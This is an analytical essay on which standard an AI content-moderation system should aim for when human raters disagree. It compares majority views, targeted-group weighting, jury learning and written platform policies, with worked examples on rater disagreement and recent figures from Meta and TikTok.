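# Which normative standard an AI moderation system should target when human raters disagree

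## How human judgements become a moderation system's standard

Content moderation is deciding which posts an online platform keeps up and which it takes down. Platforms publish rules for these decisions and enforce them with paid reviewers, user reports, and software. An AI moderation system is software that takes in a post and returns a decision, or a score that leads to one. Its developers build and test it with judgements that people have made about other posts.

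Human raters often disagree. *Who Decides?* (2022), an article from Stanford University's institute for human-centred AI, cites work by the computer scientist Mitchell Gordon and colleagues in which up to a third of expert annotators disagreed over whether an average comment was toxic. A moderation system cannot match every rater, so its developers need a target standard, which determines whether its decisions are right or wrong. They often adopt one without stating it, through choices about data and testing that look purely technical.

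### From a post to an automated decision

The usual process has four steps. First, raters, the people who judge whether a post breaks a rule or should come down, give each post in a sample a label such as "remove" or "keep". Second, an aggregation rule, most often a majority vote, combines several raters' labels for each post into one. Third, engineers use the labelled posts to train a classifier, a program that takes in a text and returns a category or a probability. Alternatively, they give a large language model the platform's written policy (its stated rules, with their definitions and exceptions) and have the model apply it. Fourth, they score the system on held-out posts, which people have labelled but which were not used in training.

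An invented case, which later sections reuse, illustrates the choices involved. In a post, a user describes themself with a reclaimed slur, one that members of the group it names use among themselves without hostility. Ten raters, four of them from that group, judge the post and vote 6 to 4 to remove it.

| Raters | Remove | Keep |
|---|---|---|
| From the group the slur names | 1 | 3 |
| Not from the group | 5 | 1 |
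| All ten | 6 | 4 |

Under majority vote, the training data will record this post as "remove", as if all ten raters had agreed. A classifier trained on many such labels will tend to remove similar posts.

### Raters, questions and votes

A moderation system's standard depends first on who is in the rater pool, the people whose labels the developers collect and combine. *Content Moderation Futures* (Blackwell, 2025) summarises earlier research on where much of this labour comes from. On-demand workers hired through marketplaces such as MTurk produce training labels. Contractors in lower-wage countries enforce the rules on live posts, judging hundreds of items a day with seconds for each. Neither workforce is a sample of the public or of a platform's users.

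The people who run a forum seldom choose the pool either, because they rely on models and datasets that others made. Gordon calls such a pool an implicit jury. He and his colleagues built a system that lets a forum's moderators choose the jury explicitly. It predicts how each annotator would vote on a new comment, draws 100 juries with the requested make-up, and reports the spread of their verdicts. Eighteen moderators of forums on sites such as Reddit and Discord each specified a 12-person jury by gender, race and political viewpoint. Stanford HAI reports that their juries had nearly three times as many non-white members as the implicit jury, and that the verdict changed on 14% of comments. The votes were predictions, and a changed verdict is not necessarily a better one.

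In the ten-rater case, the verdict depends on who is in the pool. The four group members alone would keep the post, 3 to 1. If group members and other raters kept voting at the same rates, the majority would change from "remove" to "keep" once group members made up more than four-sevenths of the pool.

The wording of the question matters as well. Barnoy (2026), in *Hybrid Moderation in Practice*, analysed a survey run by OpenWeb, which supplies the commenting software for AOL, a US news portal. The survey asked 863 registered users whether to leave or remove each of ten real AOL comments, and they chose to leave the comment in 66% of 8,588 decisions. In about 35% of those "leave" decisions, however, the user's stated reason was that the comment was toxic but not toxic enough to remove. If the survey had instead asked whether each comment was toxic, and these users and everyone who voted for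 removal had answered yes, about 57% of the labels would have been adverse instead of 34%. A classifier trained on those answers would be far stricter than these users wanted the site to be.

Raters answer both of those questions by giving their own view, a practice researchers call descriptive annotation. In prescriptive annotation, raters apply a given rule regardless of their own view. For example, a group member who sees no harm in the self-applied slur might still label the post "remove" under a rule that bans the word outright.

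Raters also need the relevant facts. OpenWeb showed its users only the text of each comment, with no username, thread or headline, so they could not tell whether someone who used a reclaimed slur belonged to the group it refers to. Some people's judgement of such a comment is identity-sensitive, meaning that it depends on who wrote the comment. They cannot make that judgement if the labelling form hides the author.

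The next step is to combine the votes. Suppose six of ten raters vote to remove a post, including one of the four raters in one group and five of the six in another. A simple majority rule removes the post, but a two-thirds rule keeps it. If the two groups count equally, support for removal averages 54%, so the post narrowly comes down. Developers can also train the classifier to return 0.6 for such a post, matching the share of raters who voted to remove it. This preserves the disagreement, but someone must still set the score at which the platform acts. The post would come down at a threshold of 0.5 and stay up at 0.7.

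Giving a language model the written policy only partly removes the influence of human judgements, because policies contain terms that need interpretation and the model's interpretation comes from its training. According to heise online's *Meta increasingly relies on AI moderation instead of human reviewers* (2026), which summarises Financial Times reporting, the models Meta uses on Facebook and Instagram learned partly from human reviewers' past decisions on appeals. Meta had also told employees to switch from Google's Gemini to its own model, Muse Spark. Because two models can interpret the same clause differently, such a switch could change decisions on contested posts, those that careful raters still label differently, even if the rules stayed the same.

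### Scoring a system against people

Testing a moderation system requires treating someone's labels as correct. Meta's *Transforming content enforcement with AI* (2026) describes comparing each new system's decisions with those of the company's "most experienced reviewers". It also states that the Community Standards, Meta's written policy, still define what its platforms allow. The policy is therefore the declared standard, but the systems are tested against senior reviewers' interpretations of it. If those reviewers all misread a clause in the same way, the comparison would not count a model's identical misreading as an error.

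Two measures dominate this kind of scoring. The agreement rate is the share of posts on which two labellers, human or machine, give the same label. Suppose two raters each label 100 posts and each remove 20:

| | Second rater removes | Second rater keeps | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| First rater removes | 10 | 10 | 20 |
| First rater keeps | 10 | 70 | 80 |
| Total | 20 | 80 | 100 |

The two raters both remove 10 posts and both keep 70, so their agreement rate is 80/100, or 0.80. Some of that agreement would occur by chance. If each rater had independently removed a random fifth of the posts, both would remove a given post with probability 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.04 and both would keep it with probability 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64. Chance agreement is the sum, 0.68.

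Cohen's kappa corrects for this. It divides the agreement the raters achieved beyond chance by the most they could have achieved beyond chance:

kappa = (agreement rate − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement) = (0.80 − 0.68) / (1 − 0.68) = 0.375

Perfect agreement gives a kappa of 1, agreement at the level of chance gives 0, and anything worse than chance is negative.

Correcting for chance agreement matters because most posts stay up. A program that keeps every post agrees with the first rater on 80 posts out of 100, as often as the second rater does, but its chance agreement is also 0.80, so its kappa is 0. The effect is more extreme on a real platform. TikTok removed about 0.4% of the videos published in the second quarter of 2026, according to allAfrica's *Kenya*, a news report on the platform's enforcement figures. A program that removed nothing would have matched the platform on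 more than 99% of videos.

Barnoy used both measures to compare the AOL users' decisions on the ten comments with those of OpenWeb's AI system and its paid moderators. Users and the AI system agreed in 64.67% of decisions, with a kappa of 0.189. Users and moderators agreed in 54.31%, with a kappa of 0.086. Given how often each party kept comments, chance alone would have produced agreement of about 56% and 50% respectively, so neither pair agreed much more often than chance. The sample is small, with two comments for each type of violation and a single moderator's verdict on each comment. The AI system's decisions were also provisional, because it either published a comment and sent it for a human check or held it until a human approved it.

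The item-by-item results show that which of the AI system's decisions count as correct depends heavily on whose judgements it is scored against. It agreed with the majority of users on six of the ten comments and with the moderators on six, but only three comments were in both sets. An overall score would hide this difference. Two of the user majorities were also below 51%. Barnoy declines to treat users, moderators or the AI system as the gold standard, and asks instead whose standards a platform is applying when it divides the work among them.

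### Who moderates large platforms in late 2026

That division of work is shifting quickly. In March, Meta (2026) announced that it would deploy more advanced AI systems over the next few years and rely less on outside vendors for content enforcement. Bloomberg's *Meta to Reduce Role of Outside Content Moderators in Favor of AI* (2026) reported that the new tools are based on large language models. By June, Meta said AI was doing 50% of its content review, according to an Axios story cited in Hutchinson's *Meta plans to replace 90% of content review staff with AI* (2026). The company aims to have AI handle 90% of moderation tasks for some types of content by the end of the year, heise online reports.

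Meta's staff still write policy, train and evaluate the models, and make the highest-stakes decisions, such as appeals over disabled accounts and reports to law enforcement. Users can report posts and appeal decisions.

Some Meta employees think the change has gone too far. In November, several told the Guardian that layoffs had cut some moderation teams by half or two-thirds, and that the automated tools handle nuance poorly, especially outside English (*Meta insiders warn AI moderation push risks sweeping political consequences*, 2026). Meta replied that in its own latest tests the new systems made 13% fewer mistakes than humans and found 10% more violations. A count of mistakes, however, depends on whose label the testers took as correct.

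TikTok has automated further. allAfrica reports that in the second quarter of 2026, automated systems accounted for 97.4% of TikTok's video removals worldwide, the highest share so far, and that 99.5% of removals came before any user had reported the video. Staff review the more complex and disputed cases, including videos that users report, according to 1news.az's *TikTok removed about 600,000 videos in Azerbaijan*. Users therefore influence decisions mostly after a removal, by appealing, and TikTok reinstated about 6.3 million videos on appeal during the quarter. *TikTok is cutting human moderators in favour of AI* (Elton, 2026) reported in November that the company is reducing its human workforce. Having fewer reviewers also means fewer new human labels for training and testing, unless platforms collect them separately.

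### The candidate standards

A moderation system could target any of six standards. The first is the public's judgement, under which a removal is right when most people, or most of a platform's users, would remove the post. The second gives the decision, or extra weight in it, to members of the group that a slur or threat concerns. The third is the platform's written policy, under which a decision is right when it applies the stated rules correctly, whether or not raters like the outcome. The fourth is a community's own standard, which allows the same post to stay up in one forum and come down in another. The fifth is human rights law, which would require a platform to justify each restriction by international norms on free expression and protection from harm. In *Respecting Human Rights When Using LLMs in Content Moderation* (2026), the Oversight Board, which reviews Meta's moderation decisions,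 announces its research into how language models could meet such norms. The sixth is public deliberation, which would take the standard from a group of ordinary people who have heard evidence and argued with one another before deciding.

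## The judgement of the public or of the people targeted

The public's judgement and the targeted group's are both standards based on people's own views, but they differ in whose views count and how heavily. Under the public standard, everyone in a representative sample has an equal vote. The targeted group is the people a post attacks, or those named by a slur it repeats. In the ten-rater case, this is the group the slur names, even though the post's author belongs to it and means no harm.

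### The case for a representative majority

Removing a post affects more people than its author and the group it mentions. Other users lose something they might have wanted to read or answer, and everyone who posts afterwards has to guess what will be removed. Because they all share the space, each has a claim to an equal say in how it runs. Following the majority on any single post also overrides fewer people than going against it would. And a platform that counts votes equally does not have to sort its users into groups or decide which groups deserve more influence.

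The public may be too divided for its majority to mean much, especially in the United States, where many people expect each party to defend different groups. *Illusory interparty disagreement* (Solomon, Hall and colleagues, 2024) tested that expectation on 3,357 Americans in December 2023. Each participant read four descriptions, each of a series of hateful posts, and chose whether to remove the posts and whether to deactivate the account. The researchers randomly varied the group under attack, the poster's party and position in society, and the severity of the language.

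Participants removed posts attacking Black people in 60.4% of cases, Jewish people in 58.6%, Palestinians in 54.8% and White people in 54.6%. Republicans and Democrats both prioritised posts attacking Black or Jewish people over posts attacking White people, and both removed more posts as the language became more severe. Neither group was harsher on authors from the other party. Their clearest disagreement about targets was over Palestinians. Democrats prioritised posts attacking Palestinians over posts attacking White people, but Republicans did not.

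Participants also predicted which posts a typical member of each party would remove. Democrats underestimated how often Republicans would remove posts attacking Black, Jewish or Palestinian people, and overestimated how often they would remove posts attacking White people. Republicans underestimated how often Democrats would remove posts attacking White or Jewish people. A majority standard might therefore have broader support than partisans expect.

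The parties shared an order of priority, but a moderation system also needs a cut-off. Two people can rank ten posts identically and still disagree about whether to remove the worst three or the worst seven. Democrats in this study were roughly 10 to 20 percentage points more likely than Republicans to act against most kinds of post, and 24.9 points more likely to remove dehumanising ones. Appel, Pan and Roberts (2023), in *Partisan conflict over content moderation is more than disagreement about facts*, found a similar gap for misinformation. Republicans who agreed that a headline was false were half as likely as Democrats to want it removed.

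Other surveys also find that people largely agree about what makes a post worse. *Citizen preferences for online hate speech regulation* (Munzert, Traunmüller and colleagues, 2025) reports a 2019 survey in which 2,622 Germans and Americans each saw eight invented social media posts. Extremely violent posts, such as calls to kill members of a group, were 55 percentage points more likely than mildly discriminatory ones to attract support for a platform sanction. The identities of the individual sender and recipient made almost no difference. But respondents could still be split over whether to delete a severe post. The statement "Women should be punched in the face" ranked among the six most hateful in both countries, yet no more than 52% of respondents wanted the platform to delete it.

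The public's judgement also depends on which country's public is asked. In *Ideology and free speech values predict content moderation preferences*, Theocharis, Kosmidis and colleagues (2026) showed 13,475 people in ten countries a post that called for the punishment of "those filthy animals". Overall, 72.4% wanted the platform to remove the post or suspend its author, and only 6.9% wanted it to do nothing. Support for these penalties was similar whether the post attacked someone for their ethnicity, gender or sexual orientation, but noticeably lower in the United States than in countries such as France and Brazil. A platform that followed the majority of its users worldwide could therefore remove posts that most of its American users would keep.

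The study used a post chosen to be unmistakably hateful. Public agreement of this kind is widest on posts that almost any group of raters would remove, so it is weaker evidence for following the majority on contested posts.

### Why the targeted group might deserve more weight

The people a post is about are often harmed most by a wrong decision. If a threat stays up, it may frighten them into leaving the conversation. If the system removes their own use of a reclaimed slur, they lose a way of speaking to each other. A rater outside the group can make either mistake and be little affected by it.

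Members of the targeted group may also understand the post better than other people do. *Jury Learning* (Gordon, Patel and colleagues, 2022) suggests that LGBTQ+ people may be more informed about transphobic comments than the population at large, and compares this to giving more weight to doctors with relevant training when doctors disagree about a scan. This argument treats the group's votes as evidence about what the post means, whereas the argument from harm treats them as claims about what its members should have to put up with. A group might deserve extra weight for only one of these reasons. For instance, anyone can understand a plainly worded death threat, so knowing how the group uses words adds little, but the threatened group still has the most at stake.

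Finally, equal voting is easiest to defend when people who lose one vote can expect to win others, which persistent minorities cannot. A group that makes up a tenth of a platform's users and reads one kind of post differently from everyone else can lose every vote on that kind of post. Gordon and colleagues make a related criticism, that unexamined majority rule tends to shut out minority viewpoints.

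The ten-rater case shows the arithmetic. The removal share, the proportion of the pool that votes to remove a post, is a weighted sum over the groups in the pool:

removal share = sum of (group's share of the pool × group's removal rate)

The group's removal rate was 25%, and the other raters' was about 83.3%. With the group at 40% of the pool, the removal share is

0.40 × 25% + 0.60 × 83.3% = 60%

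If the group makes up only 10% of the pool and everyone votes at the same rates, it becomes

0.10 × 25% + 0.90 × 83.3% = 77.5%

Support for removal has risen by 17.5 points without anyone changing their mind about the post.

| Targeted group's share of the pool | Removal share | Simple majority | Two-thirds needed to remove |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 48.3% | Keep | Keep |
| 40% | 60.0% | Remove | Keep |
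| 20% | 71.7% | Remove | Remove |
| 10% | 77.5% | Remove | Remove |

A two-thirds rule gives the group more protection here. Its members can save the post if they make up more than two-sevenths of the pool, about 29%, compared with four-sevenths under a simple majority. But at 10% of the pool, they cannot save it under either rule.

The two-thirds rule helps this group only because its members want the post to stay up. Suppose instead that a post contains a coded insult that insiders recognise and most outsiders miss, so that 83.3% of the group and 25% of everyone else would remove it. If the group makes up 10% of the pool, about 31% of the pool would remove the post, so it stays up. The group would have to make up about 43% of the pool for a simple majority to remove it, and about 71% under the two-thirds rule. Requiring a larger majority protects a minority's speech but makes it harder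 for that minority to get attacks on it taken down.

### How jury learning sets the weights

Jury learning, the method behind the moderators' juries described in the previous section, lets developers change these weights without recruiting new raters. It has three steps.

1. A model learns to predict how each individual rater in a dataset would label a comment that nobody in the training data has seen. Gordon and colleagues trained theirs on ratings from 17,280 people, with five ratings per comment, on a scale from 0 (not toxic) to 4 (extremely toxic). The model combines information about the comment's text, the individual rater and the groups that the rater belongs to, much as a film service predicts one viewer's rating from that viewer's history and from similar viewers.
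2. The developer or moderator chooses the jury's composition, for example by reserving six of twelve seats for women. The composition can change with the post, so that a comment about racism goes to a jury with more Black members.
3. The system fills the seats with randomly chosen raters who fit the description and averages their predicted ratings. It repeats this for 100 juries and takes the median of the 100 averages. In this experiment, a result of 1 ("slightly toxic") or more counted as toxic.

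The software can also search for the smallest change in the jury's composition that would reverse the verdict, so a moderator can see how much the result depends on who is on the jury.

Jury learning predicted ratings better than a standard classifier, which gives one answer for everybody, but its predictions were far from exact. On individual ratings, its average error was 0.61 points, compared with 0.90 for the standard classifier. Among the racial groups compared, the standard classifier was least accurate for Black raters, with an average error of 1.12, compared with 0.65 for jury learning. On 550 comments that ten people had rated, jury learning missed the average rating by 0.27 points and the standard classifier by 0.41.

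The moderators' juries changed 13.6% of verdicts on average, disproportionately on divisive comments. Random pairs of ratings of the same comment disagreed 46.4% of the time when the verdict changed and 37.2% of the time when it didn't. Of the 16 moderators whose juries the researchers could analyse, 13 said they wanted diversity or equal representation and 10 gave priority to groups that the sample comments targeted, so most of the moderators were not choosing purely between the public and the targeted group.

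The 13.6% figure does not isolate the effect of the jury's composition. Gordon and colleagues compared the moderators' juries with the standard classifier, not with a jury that matched the original dataset's make-up, so some verdicts may have changed because jury learning is a different and more accurate model. The figure also concerns whether a comment is at least slightly toxic, a much lower bar than most people would set for removal.

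### Who benefits from each pool

Chen and Lee (2026), in *Whose Judgments Count?*, studied removal directly in an edited version of the same dataset. In their sample, 16,221 US respondents gave 501,540 ratings of 102,463 comments from Twitter, Reddit and the message board 4chan. After rating a comment's toxicity, each respondent said that it should be allowed, that it depended on the context, or that it should be removed. Chen and Lee counted only the last answer as a vote for removal, and respondents gave it 15.4% of the time.

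They then compared people who had judged the same comments, adjusting for age, education and political affiliation. Every group that they identify as more exposed to hostility was somewhat more likely to want removal:

| Respondents | Predicted probability of voting to remove |
|---|---|
| Women | 0.33 |
| Men | 0.30 |
| Asian | 0.39 |
| Black | 0.35 |
| Hispanic | 0.33 |
| Lesbian, gay or bisexual (LGB) | 0.33 |
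| Not LGB | 0.31 |

White respondents were less likely to vote for removal than Asian, Black or Hispanic respondents. The probabilities in the table are all well above 15.4% because the statistical model can only use comments on which respondents split, which excludes more than half of the comments. Even on these contested comments, most of the differences are only a few points.

To see how such differences affect what stays online, Chen and Lee simulated moderation by pools of 20 people. In each run, they drew a pool with a chosen demographic make-up. For each comment that at least one pool member had rated, they randomly picked one of those members and followed that person's recorded vote. They did 2,000 runs for each make-up. A group's share of the pool therefore roughly determines how many decisions its members make, so a minority has some influence instead of losing every vote.

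They judged the results by each group's own toxicity ratings:

toxicity reduction = (average rating before moderation − average rating of the surviving comments) / average rating before moderation

If women rated all the comments at 1.00 on average and the surviving ones at 0.85, the toxicity reduction for women would be 15%.

Groups generally saw a larger reduction when more of their own members were in the pool. As the share of men in the pool rose from 10% to 90%, the reduction for women fell from 22.5% to 12%. In pools with few LGB members, LGB respondents saw a reduction of about 10%, compared with 18% for everyone else. The reduction for Black respondents reached nearly 30% when Black raters dominated the pool, but it was the lowest of any racial group in almost every other pool.

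Chen and Lee also simulated four more realistic pools. One matched the US population, two matched survey respondents with and without moderation experience, and one matched the published age, gender and education of Reddit moderators, 76% of whom are men. The Reddit-like pool reduced toxicity by 15.0% for men and 12.1% for women, while the pool that matched the US population reduced it by 14.9% for men and 17.5% for women. This supports the case for using the public's judgement in one respect, because the representative pool served women considerably better than the mostly male one and served men almost equally well.

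However, proportional representation did not give every group an equal reduction. Black respondents had the smallest reduction of any racial group in all four pools, between 10.6% and 13.5%. For LGB respondents it was between 9.3% and 11.4%, compared with 14% to 18% for everyone else. The US population sample that Chen and Lee used was about 15% Black and 6% LGB, or about three people and one person in a pool of 20. The remaining members made most of the decisions, and they left up more of what Black and LGB respondents found toxic. The reduction for LGB respondents matched that for everyone else only when about 40% of the pool was LGB, several times their share of the population.

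The gaps remained when several raters decided together. Under a majority of five, the gap between LGB respondents and everyone else closed only when LGB raters made up roughly 70% of the pool, and the gap between Black and White respondents closed when Black raters made up roughly 60%. The LGB gap was larger when any one of five raters could remove a comment. In the four realistic pools, that rule left LGB respondents 7.6 to 15.6 points behind everyone else, compared with 4.2 to 6.4 points under the majority rule, probably because it gives every rater the same power to remove comments and most raters in those pools are not LGB.

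The respondents gave their own views and had no platform rules to apply, so Chen and Lee's simulation cannot show what would happen if the same people applied a written policy. It also leaves out appeals and professional review. The respondents were Americans from Amazon's Mechanical Turk who were younger and more educated than the general population, and the comments they rated overrepresent toxic and divisive material.

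The results for groups of raters also depend on estimated votes. Each comment had only about five ratings, so Chen and Lee used a model similar to jury learning to estimate how the other respondents would have voted. The model matched each group's overall removal rate to within about one point, but at first it reproduced only about half of the differences between groups on the most toxic comments. After a correction, it reproduced 69% to 81% of them. The simulation with one rater per comment uses only recorded votes.

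That simulation has a different weakness, because small groups rated few of the comments. Only 12% of comments had at least one Hispanic rater, and under 1% had two. The person whose vote decided what happened to a comment could therefore also be the only one whose rating represented Hispanic respondents, which would make the group look well protected whenever its members were in the pool. This may explain why moving from the representative pool to the Reddit-like pool or the one with moderation experience cut the reduction for Hispanic respondents from 26.6% to about 15% with recorded votes, but by only 3 to 4 percentage points with imputed votes. The gaps for Black and LGB respondents are better supported, since they appear with recorded votes and under all seven decision rules with imputed votes.

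Even so, part of those gaps may come from how Chen and Lee measure protection. Black and LGB respondents rated the same comments about 0.3 points more toxic than White and non-LGB respondents. If moderation lowers two groups' average ratings by the same 0.15 points, the reduction is 15% for a group that started at 1.0 but only 11.5% for one that started at 1.3.

### Disagreement within groups

Giving the targeted group more weight assumes that its members tend to agree. Chance, Pattichis and colleagues (2026), in *IYKYK (But AI Doesn't)*, tested this assumption with reclaimed slurs. They recruited Black people, LGBTQ+ people and women through organisations for these groups in AI research. Of these recruits, 21 labelled posts containing a slur for their own community, with 100 posts per slur. Among other questions, they answered whether each post should be reported as hate speech.

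Agreement was low for all three slurs. Krippendorff's alpha, which is interpreted like Cohen's kappa but can handle more than two raters, was 0.06 for the n-word, 0.15 for the f-word and 0.21 for the b-word. Agreement on whether to report a post was only slightly higher when raters assumed that the author belonged to the group (0.18) than when they assumed that the author was an outsider (0.15). For comparison, alpha for the removal votes in Chen and Lee's much broader sample was 0.14.

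The study had six to nine annotators per slur, mostly from one professional field, so it cannot show how divided these communities are. But it is evidence against asking a handful of members and treating their answer as the group's. If 60% of a group would keep a post, a random panel of five members would still vote to remove it about 32% of the time, and even a panel of 51 would do so about 7% of the time.

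Disagreement within the targeted group is not in itself a reason to prefer the public's majority, because the public is divided too. A divided group can still differ from everyone else on average, as the targeted group does in the ten-rater case, where one of its four members voted with the outsiders. Jury learning allows for division within groups by predicting individual votes instead of giving each group a single opinion. Internal disagreement is a bigger problem for the argument from knowledge, because if members disagree about what a use of a slur means, membership alone does not give them the answer. They may still have the most at stake.

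### When targeted people want less removal

Deferring to targeted groups does not necessarily mean removing more, as the ten-rater case shows. There is also some survey evidence against the idea that being attacked makes people stricter. Munzert and colleagues found that people who said they had been targets of hate speech were no more likely than others to want sanctions. That group included people attacked for any reason, so the finding does not show what any particular community wants.

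In Chen and Lee's data, Black and LGB respondents were more likely than White and non-LGB respondents to vote for removal overall, but their support for removal rose less steeply as their own toxicity ratings increased. Some of them evidently found comments very toxic and still did not want them removed. Many of the AOL users in the previous section responded the same way to milder comments. Chen and Lee's measure counts leaving such a comment up as a failure to protect the group, even if its members chose to keep it.

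A platform that wants to defer to a targeted group therefore has to ask the group's members whether a post should be removed, and give "keep" votes as much weight as "remove" votes. If it asked only how offensive they find a post, and then removed whatever scored highly, it would be relying on its own guess about what offended people want rather than on their judgement.

Members of a targeted group may also mostly want what everyone else wants. In exploratory checks, Solomon and colleagues found no notable differences in their effects by participants' race or ethnicity. If that held more widely, giving extra weight to the group's judgements would change few decisions about openly hateful posts. It would matter mainly for posts like the self-applied slur, which group members and outsiders may read differently.

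### Who decides which groups count

The most serious difficulty for the targeted-group standard is that someone has to choose the groups and their weights. A post may attack one group while quoting another, or insult people who belong to several groups at once. In one example from Gordon and colleagues, women get more jury seats when a tweet contains the hashtag #metoo. A rule this simple would also give women more seats when a post used the hashtag to attack a man. The available data limit the choice further. The researchers could not fill some of the seats that moderators asked for because the dataset had too few people with the requested combinations of identities.

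Political groups make the problem harder. In Munzert and colleagues' experiment, American respondents judged attacks on their own ideological side more harshly and attacks by it more leniently. If conservatives or liberals had extra votes on posts about themselves, each side might use those votes to remove its critics' posts. A platform could limit extra weight to groups with a history of persecution, but people disagree about which groups should qualify. In Solomon and colleagues' study, Democrats and Republicans agreed about giving priority to Black and Jewish people but disagreed about Palestinians.

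Defenders of weighting can reply that a platform using equal votes must still choose who votes, whether its users, a country's adults or the members of one forum. The national differences that Theocharis and colleagues found suggest that this choice could change the outcome. Hiring the cheapest raters also gives some groups more weight than others, without anyone defending those weights. This shows that every pool of raters needs a justification, but equal votes within a stated population are still simpler to justify than a separate set of weights for each kind of post, and harder for the platform to manipulate.

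To limit abuse of such weights, Gordon and colleagues propose that platforms publish their juries' composition and let outsiders test how other juries would have ruled. They also suggest letting people with a stake in the outcome challenge the selection, as lawyers can challenge the exclusion of jurors in American courts. Publishing the composition puts raters' privacy at risk, because their records may include facts such as their sexual orientation, which someone might trace back to them.

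Gordon and colleagues also warn that a platform could use juries to avoid taking a position on what it allows and to avoid blame for the results. A user whose post is removed would learn that a certain mix of people would probably have objected to it, but not which rule it had broken.

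## The platform's written policy

With a written policy, the platform can tell a user which rule their post broke. Much of the case for this standard depends on what users can do with a published policy.

Users can read a written policy before posting and reword a draft that comes close to a limit. They can't consult a pool of raters in advance, and the raters' verdict may change when the platform hires different people. Users can also appeal a removal under a written policy by arguing that the reviewer misread a definition or overlooked an exception, whereas users appealing a majority vote can only argue that other people might have voted differently.

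A written policy also applies the same rules to everyone. If it includes an exception for a small group's way of speaking, that exception protects the group's members every time, without requiring a majority of raters to side with them on each post.

On this view, a rater's private opinion of a post is irrelevant to how the system should moderate it. Similarly, a tax inspector who thinks a deduction is unfair must still allow it when someone claims it correctly, though her opinion may be a reason for the legislature to abolish the deduction.

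### Asking for an opinion or for a reading of the rules

In *Two Contrasting Data Annotation Paradigms for Subjective NLP Tasks*, Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues (2021) introduced the distinction between descriptive annotation, in which raters give their own views, and prescriptive annotation, in which they apply a given rule. They consider neither better in general, but they think anyone building a dataset should choose one. Researchers studying how views of hate speech differ need descriptive labels, while a platform whose model must apply a content policy needs prescriptive ones. In their view, most earlier datasets followed neither approach, so the labels didn't reliably record people's opinions or apply a single rule.

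When two raters disagree in descriptive annotation, both may be right, since each has reported their own view. In prescriptive annotation, a disagreement means that someone has misapplied the guidelines or that the guidelines are unclear, and the people running the project need to fix either problem.

To illustrate the contrast, Röttger and colleagues recruited 60 people in the UK through Mechanical Turk and randomly assigned them to three groups of 20. Every group labelled the same 200 tweets as hateful or not hateful. The researchers chose only tweets on which three earlier raters had split two to one.

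| Group | Question | Guidance | Agreement rate | Fleiss' kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Descriptive | Do you personally feel this post is hateful? | None | 73.9% | 0.20 |
| Prescriptive | Does this post meet the criteria for hate speech? | Detailed guidelines | 93.7% | 0.78 |
| Control | Same as the prescriptive group | A one-sentence definition | 72.5% | 0.15 |

Fleiss' kappa corrects for chance agreement among more than two raters. The agreement rate is an average over pairs of raters. If a group had split 17 to 3 on every tweet, about 73% of pairs would have agreed, close to the descriptive and control results. A 19-to-1 split on every tweet would give 90% agreement, and the prescriptive group agreed more often than that.

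The control group had only a short definition to apply, and its members agreed no more often than people giving their own opinions. They apparently fell back on their own views. The prescriptive group's higher agreement therefore probably came from its detailed guidelines, although the researchers told only that group to disregard its feelings about the posts.

### Whether a post has a feature and whether it breaks a rule

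Even when raters have a rule to apply, the wording of the question can change their labels. For *Judging facts, judging norms* (2023), Balagopalan, Madras and colleagues invented four codes of rules, for clothing, school meals, pets in an apartment building and comments on an online forum. Each code banned three features. The forum code banned threats, obscene language, and negative comments about sensitive characteristics such as race or religion.

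For each code, the researchers collected 2,000 images or comments and had 20 people judge each one under each of two conditions. Some participants answered whether each of the three features was present without ever seeing the rule, and the researchers counted a violation if a participant said yes to any feature. Others read the rule, answered whether the item broke it, and then selected the features that justified their answer.

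The feature questions produced more violations than the other method in all four settings, although the two should give the same result because each rule consisted only of its three features. The difference was 15 to 20 percentage points for meals and pets, and less than 8 points for clothing and forum comments. The average absolute difference, which prevents opposite shifts on different items from canceling out, was about 20 points for meals and pets and 10 for clothing and comments.

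The effect was relatively small for the forum comments, which are closest to real moderation. Only 3.5% of them received significantly different labels under the two methods. But a small shift can change the outcome for a contested post. If 54% of raters report a banned feature and 47% find a violation, a majority vote removes the post under the first method and keeps it under the second.

Balagopalan and colleagues suggest that people give the benefit of the doubt when they judge a violation, because a wrong decision could harm someone. A rater weighing the two possible mistakes would find a violation only if

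probability of a violation > cost of a wrongful finding / (cost of a wrongful finding + cost of a missed violation)

If the two mistakes are equally bad, the threshold is 50%. If a wrongful finding is twice as bad, it rises to 67%. A rater who was 60% sure that a comment was obscene might then report obscene language but not find a violation. The researchers offer this explanation as a hypothesis, but they did test whether participants who saw only the features lacked context. They told another group that the question was whether comments were respectful, and the share of comments with significantly different labels rose from about 4% to 10%.

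Classifiers trained on the feature answers flagged more items as violations because their training data contained more violations. Measured against people's answers to the rule question, they wrongly flagged more items in all four settings than classifiers trained on rule answers. For forum comments, switching to rule answers improved accuracy by 5.54%, compared with 2.12% from using a larger model, although the results for comments varied considerably between training runs.

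Balagopalan and colleagues count the extra violations as errors because the system is supposed to reproduce people's judgements about rule-breaking. Someone who takes the text of the policy as the standard could reply that the lenient raters were wrong, because they excused comments that had a banned feature. A platform can settle this by adding a burden of proof to the policy, such as "if in doubt, keep the post", so that raters don't each apply their own.

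This problem can affect prescriptive annotation too. Röttger and colleagues' prescriptive group judged whether posts met the criteria for hate speech, which Balagopalan and colleagues class as a factual question. The same raters might have found fewer violations if they had been asked whether each post broke a site's rules.

### Models that apply a policy from a prompt

A conventional classifier learns only from labelled posts and never receives the policy, so its developers have to retrain it when the policy changes. OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) presents an alternative, a downloadable language model that takes the policy as part of its input.

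The model receives the policy with each post, generates a chain of reasoning about how the policy applies, and returns a verdict. A developer can change the rules for the next post by editing the policy.

OpenAI's *User guide for gpt-oss-safeguard* divides a policy prompt into four parts: instructions on how to answer, definitions, criteria for what does and doesn't violate the policy, and short borderline examples. The developer can also have the model output the rule it applied and a brief rationale. OpenAI advises developers to avoid words such as "usually", specify which rule takes priority when rules conflict, and send ambiguous cases to a person.

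Human judgement still influences the model through training. OpenAI first developed the method in an internal tool, where it rewarded a model for matching human experts' judgements about how policies applied. The way the experts read policies, perhaps including how much benefit of the doubt they gave, therefore shaped how the model read them.

Models also make errors when they apply written policies. OpenAI's *Performance and baseline evaluations of gpt-oss-safeguard-120b and gpt-oss-safeguard-20b* (2025) describes a test in which models applied several policies to each text and had to match the reference label for every policy. The larger gpt-oss-safeguard model did so 46.3% of the time, the smaller one 43.6%, and gpt-5-thinking, a general-purpose model, 43.2%. Accuracy on a single policy would be higher, since a model that was right 86% of the time on each of five policies, with independent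 errors, would get all five right only 47% of the time.

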